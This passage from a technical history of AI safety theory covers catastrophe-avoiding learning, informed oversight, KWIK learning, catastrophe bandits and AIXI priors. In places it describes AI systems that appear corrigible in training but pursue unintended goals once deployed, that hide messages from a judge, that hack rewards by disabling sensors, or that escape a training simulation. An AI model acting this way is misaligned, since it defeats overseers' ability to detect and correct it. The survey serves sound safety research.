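Shah also questioned whether researchers need to train against catastrophes at all. They might instead aim for corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction and help people stay in control of it. He thought even a corrigible agent of low ability would know enough to avoid catastrophic behaviour in practice. He supported work on stronger guarantees, but thought corrigibility alone could be enough if those guarantees proved too hard or required too many resources.

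Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, replied that an agent might look corrigible on its training data and still use its intelligence to pursue an unintended goal once deployed. He thought researchers would need something like learning with catastrophes to produce a truly corrigible agent. Shah accepted this. On this view, corrigibility could still be a training target, and a more modest one than preventing every disaster, but it would not replace a guarantee about behaviour outside the training data.

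### Whether the oracle can judge

A human can serve as the oracle for a weak system, but a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human. Christiano therefore wanted the oracle to be a team of humans and AI systems that was more competent than the agent being trained. He said the team would also need a solution to "informed oversight", the problem of finding out what the agent knows about how good its action is.

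Making the judge more capable than the agent does not solve that problem, as Arbital's *Informed oversight* shows with small examples. In one, an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands over part of its answer. A more capable judge can find its own solutions, but most of them won't match the agent's numbers, so it can't tell whether the partial answer is any good. In another, the judge wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages. If it can't detect the messages, it has to give all the pictures the same score, so the agent has no incentive to leave the messages out. In both cases, the agent learns something by producing its answer that the answer itself does not reveal.

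A comment on the Arbital page notes that the Sudoku agent can prove its answer is good by showing the full solution, and the judge can reward it for doing so. But no short proof shows that a picture is free of hidden messages. A short proof can only show that a message is there, and an agent that has hidden one has no reason to supply that proof. The catastrophe oracle has the same problem, since it has to find what is wrong with a transcript that looks harmless. An agent that is rewarded for revealing such facts and also chooses the action may favour actions that give it more to reveal. The judge could instead inspect the agent's reasoning, but it would then need to understand how the agent works internally.

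Oracle errors are especially harmful in the game with the adversary, because B gets a reward of −1 for finding a real catastrophe that the oracle labels harmless. Training then steers B away from the failures that the oracle can't recognise, and A never learns to avoid them. The exhaustive search also misses these failures, so the accuracy of the oracle's labels limits how safe a hardened agent can be.

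*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises similar worries about human review of alignment research done by AI agents. It argues that optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them, and that some AI-generated solutions may rest on arguments no human can evaluate. It also says AI outputs are likely to be more correlated than those of different people, because the systems share weights, data and training methods. If so, adding AI systems to the judging team helps less than adding the same number of independent judges would, since a judge built from the same model as the agent may miss the same catastrophes the agent does.

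## 2016: two machine-learning safety agendas

Soon after *Learning with catastrophes*, two groups published lists of safety problems for machine-learning researchers, and Christiano contributed to both. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five problems in June. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Christiano at Berkeley. Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch wrote the other list for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley known for its theoretical work on highly capable AI. They thanked Christiano for many of the initial ideas.

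### What each paper asked for

*Concrete Problems* is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect), or switch off its own cameras so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It can't ask the staff about every object it might throw away (scalable oversight). It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or clean the office with harsh methods it learned on a factory floor (distributional shift).

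Amodei and colleagues chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and proposed experiments for each. To study oversight, for example, they suggested training an agent to balance a pole while showing it the reward in only 10% of episodes, to see whether it learned almost as fast as it would with the reward in every episode. They thought arguments about superintelligence were unnecessary for this work and could become needlessly speculative.

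Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, wanted methods that would still work on systems far more capable than any that existed. They therefore considered a solution unsatisfactory if it relied on the system never discovering some fact or strategy. They had in mind theorems of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They admitted that such a guarantee would seem extreme for most uses of machine learning, but thought it indispensable where one small mistake could be catastrophic.

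Taylor and her co-authors called both agendas valuable and said the main difference was that theirs covered broader and less explored topics. *Concrete Problems* also calls for "statistical assurances" about how often systems will fail, but it gives no theorem that would provide them.

### The tank classifier

The MIRI paper connects its demand for zero mistakes most directly to its first topic, inductive ambiguity identification. The aim is a system that detects when its training data do not determine how to classify a new case and then asks a human.

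Taylor and colleagues introduce the topic with a well-known parable. The US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. The researchers notice that all the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network has learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. They add an anecdote from the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory once trained a classifier to identify insects on microscope slides. The classifier used the size of the air bubbles, which varied with the day the slides were made.

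The rules "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" both fit the training data perfectly, because the data contain no Soviet tank under cloud and no American tank in sunshine. More pictures of the same kind would not show which rule is right. A good system would detect this gap and ask about a picture of either missing kind when one arrived.

Several existing methods came close. A Bayesian classifier with a variable for the importance of brightness would become uncertain about a sunny American tank, but someone has to supply the right variables. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels, but the set omits the right one about 5% of the time. Most active-learning methods, which choose examples for a human to label, assume either a very simple class of hypotheses or test cases from a fixed distribution. The second assumption fails if the Soviets learn about the classifier and start disguising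 their tanks.

### KWIK learning

The closest precedent the MIRI authors found was a framework from reinforcement learning. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, called it KWIK learning, after their title. It works as a game:

1. An adversary picks a true rule from a class H that the learner knows.
2. In each round the adversary presents a case, and the learner either gives an answer or says "don't know".
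3. If an answer is off by more than ε, the learner loses the whole game.
4. If the learner says "don't know", it sees the correct label, or a noisy version of it.

The learner may lose with at most some small probability δ, and it must keep the number of "don't know" answers below a fixed bound. Without that bound, it could win by always answering "don't know". Because the adversary chooses the cases, the guarantee holds even when the cases depend on what the learner did earlier, as they would with disguised tanks.

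A simple algorithm works when the class is finite and the labels have no noise. The learner keeps a list of every rule that fits the labels so far. It answers when all the rules on the list agree and says "don't know" when they don't. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is there without another, the peacemaker. With three patrons, Ann, Ben and Cal, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. Suppose Ann is the instigator and Ben is the peacemaker.

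| Round | In the bar | Pairs still possible | Pairs that predict a fight | Learner's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, Ben | 6 | 2 | don't know | no fight |
| 2 | Ann, Cal | 4 | 2 | don't know | fight |
| 3 | Ben, Cal | 2 | 0 | no fight | no fight |
| 4 | Cal | 2 | 1 | don't know | no fight |

In round 3, the learner can answer safely without knowing who the instigator is, because both remaining pairs give the same prediction. After round 4, only the true pair remains, and the learner answers every later question correctly.

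Whenever the learner outputs "don't know", at least two rules on the list give different predictions, so the label eliminates at least one of them. The true rule always stays on the list, so the learner can output "don't know" at most |H| − 1 times, which is five times here, and it never gives a wrong answer. With 20 patrons there are 380 pairs, so the limit is 379. A learner that memorised the outcome for each group of patrons might need over a million labels.

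In the tank example, with only the two rules "Soviet tank" and "bright picture", the learner would output "don't know" at the first sunny picture of an American tank. One label from a human would then show which rule is correct.

### What it costs to make no mistakes

The bound |H| − 1 is much worse than the bounds for learners that are allowed to make mistakes. With a million hypotheses, one of which is always right, the mixture makes at most 19 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may have to ask for help 999,999 times.

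*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives a class of functions for which the worst case is unavoidable. Each input is a string of n bits, and the right answer is "yes" for exactly one string. A learner that always says "no" until someone corrects it makes only one mistake. A KWIK learner can't risk that mistake, so it may have to ask about every string but one, which is about a million questions for n = 20. The learner has to ask these questions if a single mistake would be catastrophic.

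Noise increases the number of labels the learner needs, because one label no longer eliminates a wrong rule. To estimate a biased coin's probability of heads to within 0.1, with a 5% chance of failure, Li and colleagues' algorithm needs 185 tosses. To estimate it to within 0.01, the algorithm needs more than 18,000. The alignment forum post *reliable prediction* describes the noisy version with 100 experts who forecast probabilities. The learner answers when the forecasts of all the experts with good records are within ε of one another. Otherwise, it asks a human and adjusts the experts' records.

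Some infinite classes are also learnable. If the right answer is a weighted sum of d features and the labels have no noise, the learner outputs "don't know" at most d times. With noise, the bound grows roughly as d³/ε⁴, where ε is the required accuracy. For ten features and an accuracy of 0.1, that is around ten million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, namely small finite sets and linear rules with few dimensions. Taylor and colleagues listed this first among the framework's limits and left open what guarantees might be possible for richer classes such as neural networks.

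### When the true rule is missing

KWIK learning also depends on realizability. Suppose the list for the tank problem contains "bright picture" and "grass in the background", but no rule about tanks. Both rules may classify a sunny picture of an American tank on grass as "Soviet". The learner then answers confidently and wrongly, because it can detect disagreement among its hypotheses but not an error they all share. Li and colleagues' definition limits the number of "don't know" answers even in this case, but does not guarantee accuracy. They left extending it to missing rules as an open problem.

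In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) extended KWIK learning to problems where even the best hypothesis may have some error. They found that learning could become much slower, even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels a human must provide can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules. If each extra dimension doubled the number, 30 dimensions would require about a billion labels.

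Other researchers relaxed the ban on mistakes. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) studies learners that may make some errors, and covers infinite hypothesis classes. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) assigns a loss to each error and each refusal to answer, and proves regret bounds without assuming realizability. KWIK learning roughly corresponds to an infinite loss for an error. A finite loss makes learning easier, but the bounds no longer rule out the single error that worried the MIRI authors.

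### Taylor's version with a wrong prior

Taylor tried a different approach, which she described in a 2016 talk that appeared as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. Instead of a list of rules that contains the true one, the learner has a prior Q, which assigns a probability to every possible way of labelling the inputs. Nature draws the real labelling from another prior, P, which the learner doesn't know. The learner should do almost as well, on average over P, as if it had known P from the start. Taylor assumed that

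Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every labelling f.

This is a grain of truth with w = 1/k, so Q is a mixture with P as one component. The ambiguity is about which component is right, rather than which single rule is right.

The assumption limits the risk of rare disasters. Summing the inequality over all the labellings under which an action would be catastrophic shows that the true risk is at most k times the risk the learner calculates. Suppose k is 1,000 and the learner acts only when it calculates a risk below one in a million, and asks in all other cases. The true risk of any action it takes is then below one in a thousand.

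This protection depends on k, whereas the mixture bound depends on ln k. With k = 2¹⁰⁰, keeping the true risk below one in a thousand would require the learner to act only when it calculates a risk below about 10⁻³³, so it would probably ask about everything.

Taylor reported early results that suggested good performance without catastrophes in some settings, such as online supervised learning. She and Ryan Carey also worked on related bandit problems.

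### Guarantees in MIRI's other topics

Of the problems in the MIRI paper, robust human imitation is the one most explicitly framed as a question about guarantees. A system might safely aim to do what a trusted human would have done, given time to think. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that is given a large collection of questions with one person's answers and must answer new questions as that person would. They ask how to train it with a statistical guarantee that it will eventually give good answers reliably. As far as they knew, nobody had studied which imitation tasks allow such a guarantee.

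One candidate was a generative adversarial network, in which a second system tries to tell the imitator's answers from the human's and the imitator learns to fool it. If the second system can judge grammar but not content, the imitator learns only to write grammatical answers. In the MIRI talk, Taylor asked how much more capable the second system would have to be, and under what conditions a guarantee would follow. Variational autoencoders, which also generate data resembling a training set, could efficiently imitate only humans whose reasoning the system could run in reverse. It was also unclear whether imitation would work for hard tasks. Copying an engineer who designs a new jet engine might require a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) later built an imitation learner for the online setting.

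For informed oversight, the MIRI authors said that researchers did not yet know what kind of guarantee they would want.

The paper does give a worst-case argument under mild optimisation, which concerns systems that stop when a goal is achieved well enough. Taylor had proposed the quantilizer, an agent that starts with a distribution over actions that is safe to sample from, ranks the actions by their chance of success, and picks at random from the top 1%. This makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was in the starting distribution, so the expected harm is at most 100 times as high, whatever the harms are. If a random action has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 1,000. It is difficult to find a distribution that is safe enough to sample from and whose top 1% still contains actions that achieve the goal.

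The remaining four topics mainly required definitions and designs. A statistical theorem is of little use until someone has defined what the system should measure. For example, a measure of side effects should not reward a house-building robot for keeping the owner out of the finished house to reduce its impact on the world.

### Distributional shift in *Concrete Problems*

Taylor and colleagues regarded their ambiguity problem as technically the same as the distributional shift problem in *Concrete Problems*. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that, when used on a different distribution from the one it was trained on, would perform well most of the time and recognise when it was performing badly. They mentioned online learning as another way to formalise the problem but set it aside for simplicity.

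Their survey of existing theory begins with covariate shift, the assumption that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. Under this assumption, developers can reweight the training examples to match the new mix. If dark pictures made up 10% of the training data but make up 90% of the pictures in use, each dark picture counts nine times. The weights become very large when the distributions are far apart, and reweighting cannot help with Soviet tanks on cloudy days if the training data contain no such pictures. Developers also cannot test the assumption without labels from the new setting, so a system that relies on it may fail silently.

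The paper cites KWIK learning as an example of another approach, which assumes that the learner's class of models includes the true one. Amodei and colleagues objected, as Taylor's group did, that nature is often more complicated than any model in the class. They noted that even the class of all computer programs does not fully solve this, because a learner with finite data can choose only among programs up to a certain length, and the true one may be longer.

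They were more hopeful about methods that specify only part of the model. One such method estimates a system's error rate without labels. Suppose three classifiers each answer a yes-or-no question, err independently and equally often, and do better than chance. If each pair disagrees on 18% of the cases, each classifier must be wrong 10% of the time, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Such an estimate could reveal that a system had stopped working in a new setting. But if all three had learned to rely on brightness from the same tank pictures, they would agree with one another even when wrong, and the estimate would be far too low.

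Amodei and colleagues proposed training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and making its confidence match its accuracy on noisy and accented speech. Success would show that a method worked on those test sets, but not that it would work on every kind of speech.

### Safe exploration

Safe exploration had the largest existing literature of the five problems. Amodei and colleagues illustrated it by asking whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. A little prior knowledge is enough to choose the book, but common exploration methods use no such knowledge. Some try actions at random, and others, such as R-max, treat whatever they haven't tried as promising.

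Li and colleagues had developed KWIK learning from R-max and similar algorithms. R-max keeps track of which parts of its environment it has measured accurately and explores the parts it doesn't yet know. Taylor and colleagues kept this tracking but had the learner stop and ask a human, instead of exploring, when its answer was "don't know".

*Concrete Problems* cites theory for several safer strategies. An agent can optimise its worst-case performance instead of its average, or stay among states from which it can always return, which rules out traps. It can also start from expert demonstrations, for which the paper cites Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's reduction of imitation learning to no-regret online learning. Most of these strategies need a model of the environment, a region known to be safe or a policy that people already trust. Amodei and colleagues wanted to try these methods on modern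 systems, and proposed a benchmark of toy environments with many kinds of hidden danger.

They also considered having a human approve risky actions in advance. An agent might need approval too often, or too quickly for anyone to judge, so it would have to recognise which actions were dangerous enough to ask about. It would also need something safe to do while waiting.

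## 2016 to 2017: bounds for bandits that must avoid catastrophes

In Christiano's May 2016 model, a learner could make its catastrophic mistakes in rehearsal, but finding them all required searching every possible environment. Jessica Taylor at MIRI looked for simpler versions of the problem that known bandit algorithms could solve. Ryan Carey, whom MIRI hired in September 2016 to support Taylor's work, wrote up the ideas in three forum posts. MIRI (2016) listed the first as new in its November newsletter.

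### The penalty that ruins the bound

The posts on catastrophes put reward and risk on a single scale. In each round, an arm's payoff is

M = R − C/τ

Here R is an ordinary reward between 0 and 1, C is the probability that the arm causes a catastrophe, and τ is the risk tolerance, the chance of catastrophe that one unit of reward just justifies. Carey suggests that τ might be as small as 10⁻²⁰. Pulling an arm that is certain to cause a catastrophe would then cancel the reward from 10²⁰ perfect rounds.

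Standard bandit theory assumes losses between 0 and 1 (Krishnamurthy, *Lecture 17*, 2017), and its regret bounds grow in proportion to the range of the losses. With ten arms, Exp3's bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 after about 4,600 rounds. If losses range over 10²⁰ units, guaranteeing the same average regret takes about 4.6 × 10⁴³ rounds.

The learner lacks information, so a cleverer proof would not help much. Suppose an arm causes a catastrophe once in 10¹⁵ uses. With τ = 10⁻²⁰, using it loses an average of 100,000 units per round, far more than any reward could offset. But a learner that tried the arm a billion times would have only a one-in-a-million chance of seeing it fail. To tell this arm from a safe one, the learner needs some prior idea of where to look for failures.

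### Experts that correct the forecast

*Online Learning 1* deals with bias in forecasts rather than catastrophes. It borrows the idea of forecasting at the fixed point of a weighted group of predictors from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which Taylor co-wrote. *Logical Induction* gave an algorithm that assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal mathematical language and refines them over time.

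Each expert in the post is a rule for correcting the learner's forecast, whereas experts in the usual theory make forecasts themselves. One expert might lower every forecast by a fifth, and another might move it halfway to 100%. The learner gives each rule a weight and chooses a forecast equal to the weighted average of the corrected forecasts. If the two rules have equal weight, that forecast is 71%, because the first rule would lower it to 57%, the second would raise it to 86%, and the average of those is 71%. If the first rule keeps proving right and its weight rises to 80%, the forecast drops to 38%. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a forecast exists if the corrections are continuous and the possible forecasts form a compact convex set, such as the interval from 0 to 1.

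Because the forecast equals the weighted average of its corrections, its loss is no greater than the weighted average of their losses, for any convex loss such as squared error. The learner shifts weight towards the corrections that would have done best. With N correction rules, its regret against the best of them over T rounds grows only as √(T ln N), so in the long run no rule on the list could have improved the forecasts by a fixed amount per round. A persistently over-optimistic forecaster would violate this bound if the list contained a suitable downward correction.

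Christiano had similarly suggested comparing the predictor that saves up its errors with strategies built from its own output. The post shows how to achieve this for a finite list of continuous corrections, though it may take a lot of computation. According to a comment under the post, even approximating the fixed point is PPAD-hard in general, so there is probably no fast algorithm for it. The commenter suggests a randomised version that might run in polynomial time. According to another comment, Blum and Mansour had introduced a very similar method in 2007 for linear corrections, where the fixed point is easy to find.

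The bound also grows with the steepness of the loss function, so it is too loose to be useful when one error is 10²⁰ times as bad as another.

### Searching where failures are likely

*Online Learning 2* addresses the catastrophic case and separates learning from deployment. In an exploration phase, the learner may try any arm, including catastrophic ones, because the trials are simulated or human overseers only evaluate them. The learner then commits to one arm for deployment, and only that arm's performance counts. Each arm represents a policy that recommends an action for every input.

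The learner knows the distribution p from which inputs will come in deployment. Each arm also has a risk distribution q, which gives the probability of each input once we know that the arm has caused a catastrophe. The learner doesn't know q, but *Online Learning 2* assumes that it has a guess, g, with a grain of truth:

g(x) ≥ q(x)/a for every input x, where a is a known constant.

Suppose an arm fails on only one input, which turns up once in 10¹⁵ rounds. Then q puts all its probability on that input, and if a is 1,000, the guess g must give it a probability of at least 0.1%. The learner can expect to find the failure within about 1,000 trials by drawing inputs from g instead of p. Carey compares the guess to a red team, the attacker in Christiano's companion post.

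Failures are much more common under g than in deployment, so the learner multiplies each observed risk by p(x)/g(x) to correct the average. It divides the result by τ to get a penalty, which it caps at a(1 + ε), where ε is the allowed regret.

The cap understates the penalties of the worst arms, but the proof shows that this does no harm. By the grain of truth assumption, no single penalty estimate can exceed *a* times the arm's true average penalty. If the true average is at most 1 + ε, the estimates never exceed the cap, and the capped payoff equals the real one. If the true average is higher, the capped penalty still averages at least 1 + ε. Rewards are at most 1, so the arm's capped payoff is −ε or less. The post assumes that at least one arm carries no risk, and this arm scores at least 0, so any arm within ε of the best capped score must have an acceptable true risk.

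To find such an arm among K arms with a failure probability of at most δ, the learner needs roughly the following number of trials, ignoring constants:

- K ln(1/δ) / (τε)² if it samples only from p
- K ln(1/δ) · (a/ε)² if it samples from the guess and caps the penalty

The second formula depends on the quality of the guess instead of the risk tolerance. With ten arms, a = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the number of trials falls from about 3 × 10⁴³ to 3 billion. The post gives the speed-up as the ratio between the two payoff ranges, which is about 10¹⁷ here, but the number of trials depends on the square of the range, so the saving is about 10³⁴. The number of trials is still proportional to the number of arms, K, as in other bandit problems.

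Christiano commented that the conclusion seemed similar to that of testing an arm over and over. He wondered why the bound grew with a² instead of a, and thought it might be better to use the simplest algorithm that showed the behaviour of interest. In the example with one bad input, about 3,000 draws from the guess would expose the bad arm with 95% probability. A learner that tested each of ten arms this way and discarded any that failed would need only about 30,000 trials.

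Taylor replied that the square was almost certainly unnecessary and that little effort had gone into removing it. Taylor added that testing arms on ordinary inputs would make the bound depend on 1/τ, and that avoiding this was the main idea of the post. Christiano explained that he had meant repeated draws from the guess. Taylor then said that a difference remained, because the post's method aims for a particular trade-off between reward and risk. Discarding every arm that fails aims for zero risk, and would reject a useful arm whose risk was nonzero but below the tolerance.

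### Checking some of the rounds

In the third post, Carey dropped the known distribution of inputs and the separate exploration phase. The learner now has to decide, round by round, when to check for a catastrophe:

1. The learner sets the probability of drawing each arm, and the probability of a check if it draws that arm.
2. An adversary responds to the arm probabilities by choosing every arm's reward and risk for the round.
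3. The learner draws an arm and tosses a biased coin to decide whether to check it.
4. If it checks, it observes the arm's reward and risk but earns nothing. If it doesn't, it uses the arm for real and earns the payoff, but observes nothing.

The learner wastes reward if it checks often, but learns too little if it checks rarely. Carey's solution again caps the penalty C/τ, this time at a number z. Ideally, the learner would check with probability min(1, C/(zτ)), which is proportional to the risk until the penalty reaches the cap, and is 1 from then on. The learner doesn't know the risk, but Carey assumes it has an overestimate of this ideal probability. It checks with the overestimated probability or a small base probability γ, whichever is higher, and runs Exp3 on the capped payoffs.

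The proof first shows that the learner's true regret is no larger than its regret on the capped problem. When an arm's penalty exceeds z, the learner is certain to check it, so it never uses that arm for real. In all other rounds, the chosen arm's capped and true payoffs are equal. The cap can only raise the best arm's score.

Next, the learner must estimate the capped payoffs from the rounds it checks. As Exp3 does for arms, it divides each observation by the probability of checking. Since that probability is at least γ, no estimate is off by more than about z/γ. Azuma's inequality limits how far a series of fair bets with bounded stakes can drift, so the total error is very likely to be at most of order (z/γ)√T. Exp3's own regret has the same order in T, because its bound is proportional to the range of the payoffs it receives.

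The number of checks is limited because one arm is always safe. That arm's total payoff cannot be negative, so the learner's total payoff on the capped problem is at least minus its regret. Its rewards add up to at most T, so its capped penalties add up to at most T plus the regret. Each penalty is z times the ideal probability of a check, so the ideal number of checks is at most (T + regret)/z. The learner's overestimates may multiply this number by a constant, H, and the base rate adds at most γT checks. The learner loses at most one unit of reward per check, so the proof adds the number of checks to the regret.

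A higher cap means fewer checks but noisier estimates. Carey balanced the two by setting z = T^(1/6) and γ = 1/z, which makes both the regret and the number of checks of order T^(5/6). Neither bound depends on τ. Exp3's standard bound holds only on average over the algorithm's random choices, but the post uses it as if it held in every run. Variants of Exp3 have bounds of the same order that hold with high probability, so the argument can probably be fixed.

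For a trillion rounds (T = 10¹²), the cap is 100 and the base rate is 1%. Ignoring constants, the learner checks about 10¹⁰ rounds, or 1% of the total, and its regret is also about 10¹⁰. The expected number of catastrophes follows from the same figures. With a safe arm available, the learner's total payoff is at least minus its regret, so the penalties in the rounds it doesn't check add up to at most T + regret. Multiplying by τ turns penalties back into probabilities:

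expected catastrophes ≤ τ(T + regret) ≈ 10⁻²⁰ × 10¹² = 10⁻⁸

The learner thus has at most about a one-in-100-million chance of causing any catastrophe in a trillion rounds. With ten arms, the constants raise the regret bound to more than 10¹¹, which is over a tenth of the greatest possible reward. They hardly change the bound on the chance of a catastrophe.

The share of rounds that need a check falls slowly, as T^(−1/6). It is 10% for a million rounds and 0.1% only at 10¹⁸ rounds. Carey called the bound very loose and hoped to bring the number of checks closer to T^(2/3), the order known for a similar class of games. For a trillion rounds, that would mean about 100 million checks, or one round in 10,000.

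### What the learner must already have

Most of the safety in the third post comes from the overestimates. In the example, they must always trigger a check when an arm's risk exceeds zτ, or 10⁻¹⁸. A learner that followed this rule and otherwise picked arms at random would cause at most 10⁻⁶ catastrophes in expectation over a trillion rounds. Exp3 lowers that limit by a factor of 100 and, more usefully, steers the learner towards arms that rarely need a check.

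Carey acknowledged that such estimates would be very difficult to get, and would probably require a lot of data labelled by simulations or human operators. The estimates must never be too low, even though the adversary picks the risks after the learner has fixed its checking probabilities. They also can't be much too high, because if they lead to 100 times as many checks as the ideal, the bound for a trillion rounds allows a check in every round. And if the learner settles on perfectly safe arms, the ideal number of checks is zero, so the estimates must show that those arms are safe.

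The guess in the second post has a similar weakness because it needs a grain of truth for every arm and every input. If the guess gives zero probability to the only input on which an arm fails, the learner never tests that input, and no value of *a* satisfies the assumption.

Assuming a safe arm is more natural for systems that can avoid causing a catastrophe by staying inert. Many can, but Carey noted that self-driving cars and spy drones cannot. Later work makes comparable assumptions. *Learning When Not to Learn*, by Liaw and Plaut, lets the learner abstain, and Plaut and colleagues obtain sublinear bounds by letting it ask a mentor.

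Both posts also assume that failures during exploration are harmless. This is reasonable if overseers only read a proposed action, or if a simulation is properly sealed off. Carey pointed out that the second post's procedure would not work if the AI system could escape its training simulation. The mathematics does not account for such an escape, because it counts a catastrophe only when the learner uses an arm for real.

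MIRI did not pursue the approach for long. Its *2016 in review* (2017) lists the posts under value specification, an area where MIRI had made less progress than it expected. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, Taylor was by then working with two colleagues on how reasoning procedures such as Solomonoff induction might produce misaligned subagents. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) called the machine-learning agenda "less obviously tractable" than MIRI's other work and reported that the researchers behind it had moved on to other projects.

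## 2015 to 2018: safety theory for universal agents in Hutter's group

While the bandit posts dealt with learners that choose from a short list of arms, Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University studied universal agents, which have unlimited computing time and consider every environment a computer could simulate. Hutter had introduced the best known of these agents, AIXI, in 2000. From 2015 he and his students, including Tom Everitt and Jan Leike (who later turned to experimental alignment work), wrote a series of papers on what such agents can guarantee. They wrote several of these papers with researchers at Google DeepMind.

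### How AIXI chooses

AIXI extends the Bayesian mixture from forecasting to action. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy π is a complete rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. AIXI follows the policy that maximises

Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν), the sum running over all environments ν.

An environment ν is any computable rule that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards, possibly at random. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. The prior weight 2^(−K(ν)) halves with each extra bit, so it favours simple environments. V(π, ν) is the total future reward that π can expect in ν, with later rewards discounted to keep the total finite and the result rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule updates the weights as experience comes in. The name AIXI combines "AI" with the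 Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the mixture.

As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, although other agents can earn more in some individual worlds. Shane Legg and Hutter had defined intelligence as this expected reward, so AIXI scores highest by their definition. This made AIXI attractive to safety theorists. Nobody knew how a very capable AI system would be built, but AIXI's formula specifies what it would do, so they could prove claims about it.

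### A prior that threatens ruin

K(ν) depends on the choice of programming language. This hardly matters for forecasting, because changing the language alters the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Suppose an agent has two levers. Lever A pays 0.1 per step and lever B pays 0.9. Leike and Hutter's construction starts from any computable policy, here "always pull A", and adds a "hell" world to the prior. The hell world behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but pays zero forever after the first deviation. Let the hell world have 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. Once AIXI has learned what lever A pays, it compares two options:

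- Pulling A forever is worth 0.1, because both parts of the prior agree about it.
- Pulling B is worth nothing in the hell world and at most 1 otherwise. The second case has a probability of 1/101, so B is worth at most 0.0099.

AIXI pulls A. The payoff was equally likely under both parts of the prior, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. AIXI then faces the same choice at the next step, and it never tries B. Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior dogmatic because the fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology. The threat is sure to keep AIXI on the prescribed policy as long as that policy's expected reward stays above about 0.01 per step.

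The dogmatic prior still gives every computable environment some weight, so it satisfies realizability. It also barely harms forecasting, since the mixture bound implies that a forecaster who uses it loses at most ln 101 ≈ 4.6 nats more than one who uses the ordinary mixture. AIXI's forecasts become accurate for the actions it takes, but it gets no evidence about the actions it avoids, so the prior's bias about those can last forever.

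Leike and Hutter regarded such priors as unnatural, but had no definition of a natural one. One could require that a short program translate the chosen language into a reference language, but then which priors count as natural depends on the reference language. They also showed that the older claims for AIXI's optimality were weaker than they looked. Hutter had proved that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that the same holds for every policy, because for each policy some environment rewards it and penalizes the others. The intelligence score also depends on the language, and with some languages a policy of doing nothing scores almost the maximum.

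### Optimal in the limit

The dogmatic agent fails because it doesn't explore. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) had already asked how much exploration a universal agent needs. They called an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class, the value of its policy converges to the best value available from its current position. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only on average over time, so the agent can keep making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

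They proved that no deterministic agent can meet the strong standard in all computable environments, at least with a computable discount function. Suppose that in one world "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. An agent that meets the standard must eventually stop making long runs of "down" presses. A second world is identical until the agent makes such a run after that point, and from then on "down" always gives a reward of 1. Because the agent sees the same things in both worlds, it never makes that run and never discovers the better reward.

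An agent can meet the weak standard if the reward at each step counts a fixed fraction less than the reward at the step before. No agent can meet it under some discount functions that make the agent look further ahead as time passes. An experiment long enough to be informative may then take up a constant share of the agent's lifetime.

Leike and colleagues used a simpler exploration method, Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights and acts as if it were the true one. It does this long enough to cover most of the future it cares about, then draws again. This solves the dogmatic agent's problem in the lever example, because about one draw in 101 comes from the ordinary mixture, and eventually such a draw leads the agent to pull B. If nothing terrible happens, the agent permanently rules out the hell world. Leike and colleagues proved that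 the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero in every environment of a countable class.

Their agent does not meet the strong standard, and they left open whether any randomising agent could. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that one can if it looks only a bounded distance ahead. The agent makes exploratory expeditions at random, with a probability that falls to zero as less remains to be learned.

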